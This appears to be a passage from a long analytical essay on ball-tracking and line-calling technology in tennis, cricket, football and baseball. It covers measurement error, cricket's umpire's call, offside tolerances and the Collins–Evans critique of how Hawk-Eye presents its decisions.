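Hawkins keeps the graphics simple because, he told his interviewer, Hawk-Eye aims "to prevent officiating from being the story". By that standard, the company failed when Joe Root was out lbw to a ball that had bounced only just in line with the stumps. The graphic left the ball's path drawn over the bounce mark, making the mark hard to see, and people argued about a decision Hawkins thought was correct.

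Simple graphics seem to end arguments. Even Collins, who thinks they mislead people, accepted that the technology had stopped tennis players arguing with umpires. Day (2026) reported in *Unfortunately, humans don't trust humans* that Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's head of refereeing, defended the technology of the 2026 World Cup on the grounds that "humans don't trust humans". If a machine's answer comes with a 41% chance of error, people may not trust that either, and the player who loses the point could use the figure to dispute the call.

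Speed is a poor reason for leaving out the margin of error, at least in football, because the animation appears after the officials have decided. Finality is a better reason, but the call is final under the rules, whatever the graphic shows. Tennis could keep its one-word answer and add the percentage in small print. This would probably cause more arguments about the closest calls, and a sport might reasonably decide to avoid them.

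### What viewers take from the pictures

The evidence about what viewers infer from these graphics is mostly anecdotal. Collins and Evans met university professors with strong technical backgrounds who did not realise that Hawk-Eye's tennis "replays" were reconstructions. They also found readers' comments from 2007 on newspaper websites that questioned whether the system could measure to a millimetre, so at least some fans understood the problem. In 2020 Collins wrote that none of the commentators or fans he knew ever discussed the error in offside decisions, though many of them disliked the decisions. He quoted Manchester City's manager, Pep Guardiola, as saying "If it's offside, it's offside".

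None of this shows how many viewers overestimate the accuracy of a close call, or whether an error band would help. Researchers could test both by showing the same 1 mm call to two groups, one with the usual sharp mark and the other with an error band around it, and asking each group how often such calls are wrong. They could then compare the answers with the true figure, which is roughly 36% to 41% based on the published mean errors.

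## Rules for calls inside the margin of error

Officials would still have to decide close calls even if broadcasters showed the error band on every replay. Sports have different rules for these calls. Tennis and baseball follow the machine however small the margin, the Premier League gives attackers a 5 cm tolerance, and cricket keeps the umpire's original decision. Cricket's rule is the most complicated, partly because an lbw decision depends on a prediction of the ball's path.

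### Forecasting a ball that never arrived

A cricket ball has a raised seam and wears unevenly, so its path after the bounce depends on its spin, its hardness, the angle of the seam and the patch of turf it hits. Nobody can work out that path from the flight before the bounce. Collins and Evans concluded that the software has to rely largely or entirely on the ball's flight between the bounce and the pad.

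In 2003, Paul Hawkins of Hawk-Eye described a test of the system's forecasts. A machine bowled thousands of balls, and the software received camera pictures only until each ball was about two metres from the stumps. It then forecast the point of impact to within about 5 mm. Hawkins later gave a figure of 20 mm for balls that hit the pad very soon after bouncing. He also said that Hawk-Eye did not offer broadcasters a replay if the ball had travelled too short a distance after bouncing.

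The straight-line formula given earlier for the cricket graphic shows how quickly the error grows when the measured stretch is short or the ball still has far to travel. The table assumes an error of 1 mm in each measured position. Its last column applies the distance limits that the ICC, cricket's world governing body, set in its rules for the 2026 men's Twenty20 World Cup.

| Tracked after the bounce | Still to travel | Error at the stumps | Can a review change "not out" to "out"? |
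|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m | 1.6 mm | Yes |
| 2 m | 3 m | 2.9 mm | No |
| 0.35 m | 2.8 m | 12 mm | No |
| 0.35 m | 2.4 m | 10 mm | Yes |

Under those limits, a "not out" decision stands if the ball hit the batter 3 m or more from the stumps. It also stands if the distance was between 2.5 m and 3 m and the ball had travelled less than 40 cm since the bounce. The second limit makes sense because it applies to long forecasts based on very little data. But neither limit applies below 2.5 m, so they don't cover the ball in the last row, although its forecast is more than three times as uncertain as the one in the second row.

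If the ball hits the batter without bouncing but would have bounced before reaching the stumps, the ICC does not allow a forecast of its height, because the cameras have recorded nothing that shows how high it would have risen. The graphic then shows the path only from directly above, and the on-field umpire judges the height.

### How umpire's call works

In a review, the tracking system reports where the ball pitched (bounced), where it hit the batter and whether it would have hit the wicket. The ICC's rules for the men's and women's 2026 World Cups use the same zones:

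| Question | Clear result | Umpire's call |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ball pitch in line? | Decided by the centre of the ball | None |
| Did it hit the batter in line with the wicket? | In line if its centre was, outside if no part of it was | Part of the ball in line, but not its centre |
| Would it have hit the wicket? | Hitting if its centre was inside the outline of the wicket, missing if no part would have touched | Part of the ball touching, but its centre outside |

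To change "not out" to "out", the system must report a clear result against the batter on all three questions. The test for the second question is looser if the batter made no genuine attempt to play the ball. To change "out" to "not out", the system needs to report a clear result in the batter's favour on only one of the three.

Suppose a ball pitches in line and hits the pad in line, 1.5 m from the stumps, and the system forecasts that the ball's centre will pass 2 cm outside the leg stump. A cricket ball is about 7.2 cm wide, so its edge would still overlap the stump by 1.6 cm. The graphic would be the same whichever side asked for the review. If the umpire gave the batter out and the batter asks for a review, the batter stays out, because the ball was forecast to hit the stump. If the umpire said not out and the fielding captain asks for a review, the batter stays in, because the ball's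 centre was forecast to pass outside the stump.

In a Twenty20 match each team may make two unsuccessful review requests in an innings, and a request that fails only because of umpire's call does not count toward that limit. On other questions, such as whether the ball brushed the bat, the ICC requires a third umpire who cannot decide "with a high degree of confidence" to report that the replays are inconclusive, and the first decision stands. Under the same clause, the third umpire "shall not give answers conveying likelihoods or probabilities", so even the officials do not get the percentages that Collins and Evans wanted to show to viewers.

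The ICC raised the top of the wicket zone from the bottom of the bails to the top of them, so a review can now overturn "not out" for slightly higher balls (Muthu, 2021, *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). IANS's *Pink ball trial in day Tests, time-wasting penalties* (2026) listed many changes in the ICC's October 2026 revision of its playing conditions, but none to umpire's call.

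### Stokes's objection and Hawkins's history

After Zak Crawley's dismissal at Rajkot in 2024, England's captain, Ben Stokes, asked cricket to drop umpire's call. "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps," he said, according to Wisden. In the next match, the rule saved Stokes from an lbw. India's captain, Virat Kohli, had made the same argument in 2021. Gollapudi (2021) reported in *ICC's Cricket Committee set to back concept of 'umpire's call'* that the committee recommended keeping the rule but felt it needed explaining better to players and fans.

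At present, a review changes "not out" to "out" only if the ball's centre would have passed within the wicket's 22.9 cm width. Under Stokes's version, any contact would be enough, so the centre could pass anywhere in a band of about 30 cm, which is nearly a third wider. Bowlers would take more wickets by lbw, because umpires have traditionally given batters the benefit of the doubt on balls in the extra width.

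People often defend umpire's call as an allowance for the machine's error. Anil Kumble, the chair of the ICC committee, cited the element of prediction in the technology as a reason for keeping it. Hawkins gave an interviewer a different history. He said that David Richardson, who introduced the review system at the ICC, had trouble persuading umpires, who did not want technology to expose their mistakes. The designers therefore copied the zones from the margin the ICC already allowed when it graded umpires' lbw decisions. They also worried that giving batters out to balls that just clipped leg stump would change the character of the game. Hawkins said that Hawk-Eye was "a lot, lot more accurate than the size of the umpire's call area", and that a sport starting from scratch would probably not need the rule.

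He has an interest in saying so, but the rules for each zone support his claim. Only the question of whether the ball would have hit the wicket depends on a forecast, yet the point of impact, which is measured, can also be an umpire's call. The pitching point is measured too but has no umpire's call, so neither doubt about forecasts nor doubt about measurements explains the rule. Because pitching has no umpire's call, Joe Root could be out when a ball had pitched in line by about a millimetre.

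### When the umpire and the machine disagree

Tennis made Hawk-Eye's rulings final from the start, even for calls inside the margin of error. In a 2007 match in Dubai, Hawk-Eye ruled Mikhail Youzhny's shot in. When Rafael Nadal told the chair umpire that the ball was out, the umpire replied "I know", by Nadal's account, but still had to accept the ruling.

The rule threw away evidence, and whether that was a mistake depends on how good the evidence was. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's call is right, given how far from the line it measured the ball, and let *r* be the chance that an official is right on balls that close. If the machine measures a ball as in, the official called it out, and their errors are independent, then:

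chance the ball was in = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If the system puts a ball 1 mm in and its mean error is 3.6 mm, the wrong-call formula for tennis gives a 59% chance that the ball was in. If the umpire called it out and is right on 70% of such balls, the weight for "in" is 0.59 × 0.3 = 0.177 and the weight for "out" is 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.287. The chance that the ball was in is then 0.177 ÷ (0.177 + 0.287), or about 38%, so the umpire's call should stand.

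| Measured distance inside the line | Machine alone | After an umpire who is right 70% of the time calls it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 59% in | 38% in |
| 2 mm | 67% in | 47% in |
| 3 mm | 75% in | 56% in |
| 5 mm | 87% in | 74% in |

At 5 mm the machine's call should prevail. The change comes at about 2.4 mm, where the machine's call alone has a 70% chance of being right, because the formula gives exactly 50% whenever *p* equals *r*. With only two sources of evidence, the best rule is to believe whichever is right more often on balls that close.

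The 70% is an assumption, and it is probably too high for tennis. The rough estimate earlier gave line judges a mean error of about 16 mm. Such a judge would be right only about 57% of the time on balls the system measures at 1 mm from the line. If the system called one of these balls in and the judge called it out, the combined chance that it was in would be about 52%, so the machine's call would still be slightly more likely to be right. Judges at the baseline also tend to err towards calling balls out, because a skidding ball tends to look long, so an "out" call there is weaker evidence than an "in" call. Tennis therefore loses very little accuracy by making the machine's call final.

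When a shot too close to call ends a rally, the player who was right about the ball deserves the point, and following the machine gives it to that player at least as often as a replay does. If the machine is 59% sure of its call, following it gives the right result 59% of the time, while a replay between evenly matched players does so 50% of the time. If the server wins 65% of points and hit a shot that the machine is 59% sure was in, a replay gives the right result 53% of the time. The replay figure is always a weighted average of the chances that the ball was in and that it was out, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. A replay makes sense when there is no measurement and the umpire did not see the ball, which is when tennis uses it.

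By the same comparison, the present umpire's call zone is too wide. If Hawkins's 5 mm and 20 mm figures each cover 95% of errors, the standard deviation of the forecast is about 2.5 mm in ordinary cases and 10 mm in the hardest. An umpire who is right 70% of the time should then prevail only when the ball is within about 1.3 mm of the point where it would just touch the stump, or 5 mm in the hardest cases. The actual zone is 36 mm wide, and across most of it the machine is more accurate than any umpire could be.

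The zone also covers only balls forecast to hit the stumps. If the system forecasts that a ball will miss by 1 mm, it reports "missing" and the batter survives, even if the umpire said out. On the same assumptions, the ball would have hit the stumps between 55% and 67% of the time, so the review overturns a decision that was probably right. This is partly defensible because a ball that barely touches a stump might not dislodge a bail, but that could hardly justify 36 mm.

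The zone also does not guard against outright tracking failures. ESPNcricinfo's *Ball-tracking and the unique nature of lbw* distinguishes a margin of error, which is a range that should contain the true answer, from a mistake, which falls outside that range. In Ranchi in 2019, the graphic and the film seemed to differ by nearly 10 cm on where a ball had pitched. An error of that size at the stumps could shift the ball's predicted position from one side of the zone to the other.

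### Football's 5 cm

While Premier League VARs still drew offside lines by hand, the league began giving attackers some leeway. From the 2021–22 season, VARs used thicker lines and treated overlapping lines as onside, according to Crystal Palace's *Video Assistant Referee procedure*. Mike Riley, who ran the referees' body PGMOL, said this gave back "20 goals that were disallowed last season". The BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem* dates the approach to 2020–21, but Riley's remark suggests it began a year later.

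The Premier League kept a 5 cm tolerance after it automated its offside lines. In one weekend, the tolerance allowed two goals to stand, one for Newcastle when Bruno Guimarães was slightly ahead of Manchester City's Rúben Dias, and one for Leeds when Gabriel Gudmundsson's toe was inside the width of the line. The BBC reports the obvious objection that the league should not need a margin for error if the new technology is reliable.

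The league could answer that it regards wrongly disallowing a goal as worse than wrongly allowing one. The 5 cm threshold then implies how much worse. With hand-drawn lines, on the rough figures used earlier, a player measured 5 cm offside was actually offside about 78% of the time. Disallowing the goal at 78%, but no lower, means treating a wrongly disallowed goal as three or four times as bad as a wrongly allowed one. With a sensor in the ball and a 2 cm error for each player's body, the same 5 cm corresponds to about 96%, and the ratio rises above 20. Because the league kept the threshold at 5 cm, its standard of proof became much stricter.

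To keep the old standard, the league would have had to cut the tolerance to a little over 2 cm. But if the error in locating points on the body is really 4 cm, the tolerance should be about 4.4 cm, and the league was right to leave it almost unchanged. Outsiders can't tell which figure is correct because the error for the body points hasn't been published.

The tolerance also makes the pictures harder to read. The plane in the Premier League's animation does not line up with the players because its width includes the 5 cm, so supporters who see a toe beyond the defender may think the decision was wrong. The BBC suggests that the images could show the tolerance. This would be easy to do and would explain the only part of the decision that viewers cannot see.

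### Baseball's strike zone

In baseball, a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at counts as a strike if it passes through an imaginary box over home plate, and otherwise as a ball. An umpire makes the call. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) kept the umpire but let the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge a call by tapping their hat or helmet. Hawk-Eye cameras then settle the call in about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed, according to MLB (2026), in *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*.

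MLB publishes a margin of error of around one-sixth of an inch, or 4.2 mm, without defining it. The system ignores this margin when it rules, and can only confirm or overturn a call. CBS Sports' *How does MLB's ball-strike challenge system work?* noted that in spring training in 2026 the system overturned several calls on pitches measured less than 0.1 inch (2.5 mm) inside or outside the zone. If the published figure is a mean error, the system puts a pitch measured at exactly 0.1 inch from the edge on the wrong side of it about 32% of the time. If the figure is half of a 95% interval, the chance is about 12%. The chance is higher for closer pitches. A team whose challenge fails by a twentieth of an inch loses it, just as if it had failed by a foot, whereas a cricket team keeps its review in a close case.

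A strike zone has no painted edge, so MLB could define one. The zone is now exactly 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, an explanation from the umpire-grading site UmpScorecards, treats the change as a formal redefinition of a strike. The site used to count a call as wrong only if it was almost certainly wrong. Dropping that tolerance adds about 1.5 wrong calls per 100 pitches. That is a large increase, since the site's figure for umpires' overall accuracy, as quoted by MLB, is about 94%.

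A definition can remove doubt about where the edge is, but not about where the ball was, and it can introduce errors. If someone measured a batter as 1 cm too tall, the top of the batter's zone would be 5.4 mm too high on every pitch, which is more than the cameras' published error. MLB has one independent party measure each player and another check the result.

On accuracy alone, baseball is probably right to do without an umpire's call. On pitches 0.1 inch from the edge of the strike zone, umpires would have to be right at least 68% of the time to outweigh the machine, which seems unlikely. The umpire's opinion also counts for less once a catcher has disputed the call, because players who challenge are often right. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, the system overturned 53.3% of 4,452 regular-season challenges, and 59.4% of those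 from catchers, who have the best view.

### Does a tolerance only move the line?

Critics of tolerances say that they only move the dispute to a new threshold. If 5 cm is onside and 5.1 cm is offside, the goal still depends on a difference of a millimetre, which the system cannot measure.

A 5 cm tolerance for offside changes which mistakes the officials make, although random error can flip about as many decisions at 5 cm as at zero, and a team that loses a goal by a millimetre will be just as angry. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2.9 cm, a player ruled offside by 1 cm with no tolerance was really onside about 37% of the time. With the tolerance, a player ruled offside at 5.1 cm was really onside about 4% of the time. In exchange, many goals stand although the scorer was probably offside. The total number of wrong decisions goes up, but hardly any of them disallow a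 good goal.

This defence works only while the tolerance remains a standard of proof, as it is now, because the Premier League still applies the ordinary offside law. If the league instead defined offside as being more than 5 cm ahead, a player measured at 5.1 cm would be wrongly given offside nearly half the time, and the critics would be right. Supporters and commentators who call the tolerance the new offside line undermine the best argument for it.

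A zone that hands close calls back to an umpire can avoid the problem better than a fixed tolerance can, if its edges are in the right place. In the tennis example the edge was at 2.4 mm, where the ball was as likely to be in as out, given both the machine's reading and the umpire's call. A small measuring error there could change whether the machine or the umpire decided the call, but would not make the result less accurate. Cricket's edge is at half a ball, where the machine is almost certainly right, so a difference of a millimetre can replace a near-certain "out" with an umpire's mistake.

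The other common complaint about umpire's call is that two identical balls can have different results. In the worked example, the same 1.6 cm overlap was out for one umpire and not out for another. This is reasonable if the umpire's view is real evidence, because the evidence differs even though the balls are the same. Machine calls can also vary for the same ball. With a mean error of 3.6 mm, a tennis system would call a ball that landed 1 mm in "out" in about 41% of repeated measurements, and viewers would never know that the result could have gone the other way.

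But the reply holds only where the umpire's call adds information. At 1.6 cm of overlap the machine's prediction is already very likely to be right, so the difference between the two results comes almost entirely from one umpire's error. Stokes is right about that ball. A defender of the present zone needs an argument that doesn't rest on accuracy, and the economist Vani Borooah of the University of Ulster made a respectable one. He argued that technology should correct obvious errors and leave all other decisions to human judgement. By his figures, reviews raised the share of correct decisions from 93.1% to 95.8% in the first Ashes Test of 2013. Appeal courts similarly overturn only clear mistakes, and they accept that two judges may treat similar cases differently.

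Cricket could keep that principle with a much smaller zone. Umpire's call would match Hawkins's own figures for the error if it covered balls forecast to pass within 5 mm either side of just touching the stumps, or within 20 mm after a very short bounce. Umpires would lose most of the protection that persuaded them to accept reviews, and bowlers would gain wickets from some reviews that now leave the batter not out.

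## The sociologists' critique and the replies to it

A narrower umpire's call zone would make cricket's decisions more accurate, but the Cardiff sociologist Harry Collins doubts that accuracy should be the aim. He and Robert Evans made their case in papers from 2008 and 2012 and, with Christopher Higgins, in the book *Bad Call* (2016). Collins also wrote a paper on the philosophy of umpiring in 2010 and the draft on VAR in 2020. Collins and his co-authors accept that machines usually do better than line judges, but they worry about what the public learns from the machines and whether players and spectators can see that a decision is fair.

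### What a perfect picture teaches

Scientists and governments used to assume that people distrust new technology because they know too little science. Collins and Evans thought this obviously wrong, since scientists know far more and still disagree. The public can't learn the technical details of every field, but it can learn how science works, and that every measurement has an error. Televised sport looked like a good place to teach this, because committed fans judge each decision along with the umpire. People can also be surprisingly good with numbers that matter to them. Collins and Evans cited the anthropologist Jean Lave's work on supermarket shoppers and dieters, and pointed to gamblers who master the odds without much schooling.

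A replay that hides its error wastes this chance, and Collins and Evans thought it could also do harm. Viewers who see a machine settle a 1 mm call with no sign of uncertainty may expect machines to settle other disputes as cleanly. They compared this to the Patriot missile. During the 1991 Gulf War, its supporters claimed that it had destroyed nearly all the Iraqi Scuds it was fired at, but a congressional hearing later could not be certain of more than one. Collins pointed out in 2020 that the claim had still been useful, because Israelis who felt protected put less pressure on their government to join the war. Line-calling technology is useful in a similar, indirect way in tennis because it stops arguments, so the people who run it have little reason to discuss its errors.

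The systems do make errors that the graphics leave out, but the rest of this argument is weaker. Collins and Evans offered no evidence that a tennis fan's faith in Hawk-Eye carries over to missiles or medicine. They also worried that hidden error could make people suspicious. In their view, official secrecy about the Sellafield nuclear plant, British beef and genetically modified crops had created distrust that later hurt the government's efforts to reassure parents about the MMR vaccine. Hidden error might make some people too trusting and others too suspicious, but a theory that allows for both is hard to test.

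Two older ideas from the sociology of science suggest who is likely to trust too much. Collins summed up one of them in *Changing Order* (1985) as "distance lends enchantment". Scientists who run an experiment know about the failed attempts and judgement calls behind the result. Textbooks and news reports leave out those doubts, so people further away take the result as plain fact.

Donald MacKenzie found a more complicated pattern when he studied nuclear missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The people who produced the accuracy figures had doubts about them, and so did outsiders who opposed the missile programmes or favoured rival weapons. The most certain were the people in between, who were committed to the programme and relied on its figures but had no part in producing them. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance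 from the source of the figures dips in the middle.

Tennis fits his curve fairly well. An ITF spokesman, who was close to the measurements, told Collins and Evans that Hawk-Eye could get a call wrong if the ball landed near enough to the edge. In the middle of the curve, the LTA tells officials that live calling leaves no incorrect calls, and Wimbledon's website said that the system had "proved" a call of barely a millimetre. Federer and Nadal, who had both lost points because of Hawk-Eye's calls, doubted it. Ordinary viewers are harder to place, because they have neither a stake in the technology nor a complaint against it. Collins's simpler rule implies that they should be the most trusting.

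### Aid or decision-maker

When a cricket ball brushes a stump and the bails stay on, people think the bowler was unlucky, not that the bails were inaccurate. Everyone accepts that the wicket is broken only when a bail falls. Collins and Evans thought a tracking system could acquire the same status. It would change from a decision aid, which helps an official find out what happened, into the decision-maker, whose output settles what happened. Players would then blame a close call on bad luck rather than on the machine. In 2008 this was already beginning to happen in tennis, although only when a player challenged.

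Electronic line calling has since replaced the human call, but the rules still define "in" by where the ball lands. The ITF also tests systems against high-speed film, which would make no sense if "in" meant whatever the system reported. Players have not started to put its calls down to bad luck either. Jack Draper and Emma Raducanu thought the machine had made mistakes at Wimbledon in 2025. Players accept a fallen bail as final but argue about a computed bounce point, probably because anyone can see the bail fall, while the bounce point exists only in the software.

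Collins and Evans also pointed out that a new way of making decisions can change the game. If cricket took Hawk-Eye's lbw projections at face value, without the benefit of the doubt that umpires traditionally give batters, batters might be out more often and matches would be shorter. Some people feared this would cause a financial crisis.

### Justice that people can see

Collins's 2010 paper distinguished umpires' ontological authority, the right to decide what counts as having happened, from their epistemological privilege, having the best view of it. Umpires used to have both, but slow-motion replays gave television viewers the better view, while umpires kept the authority.

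Ryall (2012), in *Are there any Good Arguments Against Goal-Line Technology?*, described a goal that Argentina scored against Mexico from an offside position at the 2010 World Cup. The stadium screen showed everyone the replay, but the rules did not let the referee use it. Before replays, spectators assumed that the official had been fair, which Collins called presumptive justice. Now they expect transparent justice, where they can see that the decision was fair.

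Justice in this sense differs from accuracy. An impartial referee who makes a mistake that nobody else could have avoided has not been unjust. Decision aids can also appear more accurate than they are. *How should referees use technology in football?* (2010), a summary of Collins's paper, called this "false transparency".

Ryall saw the gap between what the crowd knows and what the referee is allowed to use as an argument for goal-line technology. Collins would rather show the referee the replay. In *Bad Call*, he and his co-authors analysed three Premier League seasons and proposed a "right if not wrong" rule. Under this rule, the on-field decision stands unless a video official can quickly show that it was plainly mistaken.

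When Manchester City cleared the ball against Liverpool in January 2019, the system measured it as 11.2 mm short of a goal. Collins argued that anyone watching the television replay would have given the goal, so disallowing it was unjust and broke with the way people have always played football. He told his readers that he supports Liverpool, and he calculated that the goal would have won them the title by two points. But the law requires the whole ball to cross the line, and the measurement was very probably right, so his standard would have denied City a correct decision because of how the ball looked on television.

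Collins's approach would have worked better at Villa Park in June 2020. In his draft, written about five months earlier, he had asked what a goal-line system would do if a goalkeeper dived on the ball, and suggested that it might indicate "no goal" whenever it was uncertain. This was effectively what happened when Ørjan Nyland carried the ball over his line, and a quick look at the replay would have corrected the error. Replays are good at catching obvious mistakes like this one, but measurement is better when the ball is a centimetre from the line.

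Collins and Evans's 2012 paper compared sports that use the same technology differently. Its title, which appears on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page, says that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly. It also mentions the "CSI effect", the idea that television crime dramas lead juries to expect too much of forensic evidence.

Collins later praised umpire's call because it recognises a margin of error. Some commentators complain when two nearly identical tracks lead to different decisions. Collins replied that balls with the same reconstructed track can have taken different paths. That is true, but the umpire's call zone is several times wider than the error Hawkins gave for most forecasts. Cricket, unlike tennis, tells viewers that some calls are marginal. However, a viewer who mistakes the zone for the machine's margin of error will think the machine is much less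 accurate than it is.

### Keeping the umpires' mistakes

Collins and Evans turned their view of fairness into a rule for designers, the Automated Decision Principle. Under this rule, a machine should "reproduce human systematic error while minimizing random error". They argued that the people who run it should also explain what it does and attach a confidence level to each decision.

Nobody wants to keep random errors, such as those caused by a line judge's lapse of attention, but some systematic errors have become part of the game. Umpires favour the batter in doubtful lbw decisions, and people tend to see a skidding tennis ball as out even if it first touched the line. Collins and Evans wanted the game on television to stay as close as possible to the one people play in the park.

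For lbw, the software could use a smaller set of virtual stumps, or require 99.9% confidence before giving the batter out. In tennis, it could treat a narrow strip at the back of the baseline as out. The strip would need to be wider for a fast drive than for a lob, because the illusion depends on speed. Under this rule, Nadal's forehand in the 2007 final would have been out even if it really was in by 1 mm.

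For random error near the line, Collins and Evans suggested choosing a confidence level, such as 99%. For calls below that level, the sport could always favour one side, replay the point, choose at random, or let the umpire decide. If Hawk-Eye's errors are normally distributed with an average size of 3.6 mm, a call reaches 99% confidence only when the ball is about 10.5 mm from the edge of the line. Roughly a quarter of the challenges that George Mather analysed were within 10 mm, so about that share would need the fallback. By 2019 Collins was proposing a margin of about 3 mm, within which the umpire's call would stand. Under the same assumptions, a Hawk-Eye call 3 mm from the edge would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

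The principle's main weakness is that "systematic error" covers very different things. In cricket, the benefit of the doubt given to batters is public knowledge, and both teams bat. The skidding-ball illusion affects both players but disadvantages the harder hitter more. A referee's bias towards home teams is also a systematic error, and a machine that followed the principle literally would copy it.

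Collins and Evans can't have wanted this, because they refer to errors that are part of a sport's tradition. But a traditional bias can still be unfair. *Defending technology* (2024), a philosophical defence of ball tracking, argues that any judgement about fairness must take account of research on referees' biases. A better principle would keep only the errors that a governing body is willing to write into its rules and apply equally to both sides. Benefit of the doubt would meet this standard, but keeping the strip behind the baseline would require a rule that a ball touching the line can be out, which players seem unlikely to support.

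Collins defends the strip by arguing that nobody feels wronged when the ball looks out to everyone and on every replay. This argument depends on how good the replays are. Hawk-Eye has already published high-speed stills to show how a ball can touch the line and still look out. If broadcasters showed such pictures during matches, the strip would create the sense of injustice it was meant to prevent.

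In 2010, FIFA's president Sepp Blatter made a similar appeal to continuity against goal-line technology, insisting that football must be the same game everywhere. Ryall replied that a village cricket match and a five-day Test are both cricket, although only one has ball tracking, because they share core rules. This reply also works against Collins, because the ITF's definition of "in" is the same in the park and on Centre Court, even if players in the park sometimes apply it wrongly.

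### "Sufficiently accurate"

The 2008 paper led to an exchange between Cardiff and Hawk-Eye, including an open letter to Paul Hawkins and his reply. Hawkins also answered in a Hampshire newspaper just before Wimbledon that year. In *Keeping the hawkeye on the ball*, he said that anyone "living in the sane world" would call the system sufficiently accurate. He argued that no system has zero error but somebody has to decide, and asked whether his critics wanted a debate at the net or a phone-in vote. He also said that the human eye can be wrong by a couple of centimetres, while the machine is impartial and never loses concentration.

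He was right about all of this, and the impartiality he pointed to may matter more than accuracy. Suppose a system places every ball at one baseline 1 mm too deep. Because the players change ends, both play to the same slightly shortened court, and neither gains an advantage. A line judge who is tired or overawed by a famous player might not treat them equally.

That is a good reason not to bring back line judges, but Collins and Evans had asked for Hawk-Eye to show its error. They had already accepted that the machine was more reliable than people in most circumstances. But it is least consistent on the closest calls, where a second measurement of the same ball could easily give the opposite call.

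Hawkins also claimed that the ITF had tested the system thousands of times against a high-speed camera and that it had never made an incorrect call. This can't be literally true if the mean error was 3.6 mm. About 10% of the ITF's test bounces landed within 5 mm of the line's edge. If the errors were normally distributed, the system would call roughly 30% of those wrongly, or about 60 in 2,000 test bounces. The claim makes sense only under the ITF's tolerance, which doesn't count wrong calls within 5 mm of the edge as errors.

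Hawk-Eye's more technical objection was that Collins and Evans had assumed its errors follow a normal distribution, when they do not. According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis’s Ball-Caller?*, the Cardiff researchers replied that they could not use another distribution unless the company told them more, and the company did not. The objection has some merit for large errors, because Hawk-Eye would probably have failed the ITF's test if its errors had followed a normal distribution with a mean size of 3.6 mm.

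For the closest calls, there is no need to assume any particular distribution. Suppose only that errors are equally likely in either direction, that they average 3.6 mm, and that none exceeds the ITF's limit of 10 mm. If too many errors were 1 mm or less, the others could not be large enough to bring the average up to 3.6 mm:

share of errors above 1 mm ≥ (3.6 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1) = 29%

Half of those errors would be in the direction that makes the call wrong, so a call made by a 1 mm margin would be wrong at least 14% of the time. The rate would be that low only if the system's errors were always exactly 1 mm or exactly 10 mm, which would be strange. With a mean error of 2.2 mm, the minimum is about 7%. A normal distribution with a mean error of 3.6 mm gives 41%. Hawk-Eye could reasonably dispute that figure, but it could not claim that its 1 mm calls were safe.

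Hawkins complained that the researchers had no input from him and had never seen the system tested. Collins answered that he had asked for help and Hawkins had declined. He later wrote that he and Evans had also faced claims of commercial secrecy and, at one point, a threat of legal action. Their evidence was thin, as three people had spent about 15 hours in total searching the web and academic databases. But the paper marked each gap in their knowledge and listed 18 questions for others to pursue. Its main point about 1 mm calls required only the company's own figure for mean error.

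Collins's argument was weaker where he had no published figure to work from. In his 2020 draft, he argued that goal-line technology could have far larger errors than tennis systems. He assumed 50 pictures a second, so a ball moving at 10 feet a second would travel 6 cm between pictures, making a margin of 11.2 mm meaningless. The software could reduce this error by fitting one path to the ball before a defender kicks it away and another afterwards, then finding where they meet. Collins considered this, but thought the combined errors would be very large. Tennis systems do something similar at every bounce and are usually only a few millimetres out, although the known height of the court helps. FIFA's testers also use high-speed film and would probably notice errors of 6 cm. Collins admitted that it seemed crazy for an outsider to doubt such a widely accepted system from first principles,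 and he asked the companies to publish enough detail to prove him wrong.

Stuart Miller, who ran the ITF's technical centre, gave Nature News a simpler answer in 2008: "I'm not sure that the role of Hawk-Eye is public education." Tennis has no duty to teach statistics, but a tournament that shows the public a measurement should at least avoid giving a false impression of its precision, and a line of small print would be enough to do that.

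### Which facts should count

By 2020 Collins had noticed that many fans hated offside decisions made by a centimetre or two, but hardly any of them mentioned measurement error. They seemed to think the decisions were too accurate, a complaint his earlier argument didn't explain.

His explanation drew on the philosopher John Haugeland's work on what makes something digital. A banknote with a torn corner keeps its full value because the value is in the printed symbol, whereas a stamped piece of gold loses value when somebody clips it, because the gold itself is worth something. Most sporting decisions are like the banknote. A golf ball that topples in at the edge of the hole counts the same as one that drops into the middle, and nobody minds. Offside is more like the gold. A player who is two metres ahead of the defender gains much more than one who is ahead by a toe, so fans object when both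 get the same ruling.

Collins proposed that "offside" should mean visibly offside on a television replay, with any doubt favouring the attacker. The video official would have 20 seconds to decide. A statistician he consulted objected that any yes-or-no decision about a distance needs a cut-off, and that judging it by eye only adds noise. Collins replied that a speed limit has a cut-off too, but in many countries people would be outraged by a fine for driving at 51 mph in a 50 mph zone. He argued that this tolerance works well enough even though nobody fixes exactly where it ends.

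Unlike driving, football involves an opponent, so every lenient decision for the attacker disadvantages the defending team. A rule based on what looks offside also has a cut-off, but it varies between officials and nobody can inspect it. Collins criticises reconstructions for hiding this kind of doubt. Replays can also mislead when the camera is not level with the players, but Collins would allow a widely spaced grid on the pitch, which would help.

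The philosopher Bordner (2019), in *Why You Don’t Have to Choose between Accuracy and Human Officiating*, defends accuracy but adds that accuracy depends on what a sport chooses to measure. Astronomers already knew Pluto's size and orbit when they changed the criteria for a planet and stopped calling it one. A sport that insists on human officials could likewise choose facts that people can judge by eye. American football could count only whole yards. Tennis could treat the lines as out and shape them so that the ball bounced off at an odd angle, much as it does off the metal strip at the bottom of a squash court's front wall.

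Bordner thinks this version of tennis would be ridiculous. He offers it partly to show what people would have to accept if they wanted both accuracy and unaided human officials. He argues that once a sport has decided that the ball's exact position matters, it should not track the ball with a less reliable method when a better one is available. He also doubts that people really value officials' errors. He suspects that the supposed charm of mistakes would disappear if the choice were between error-prone robots and nearly perfect human referees.

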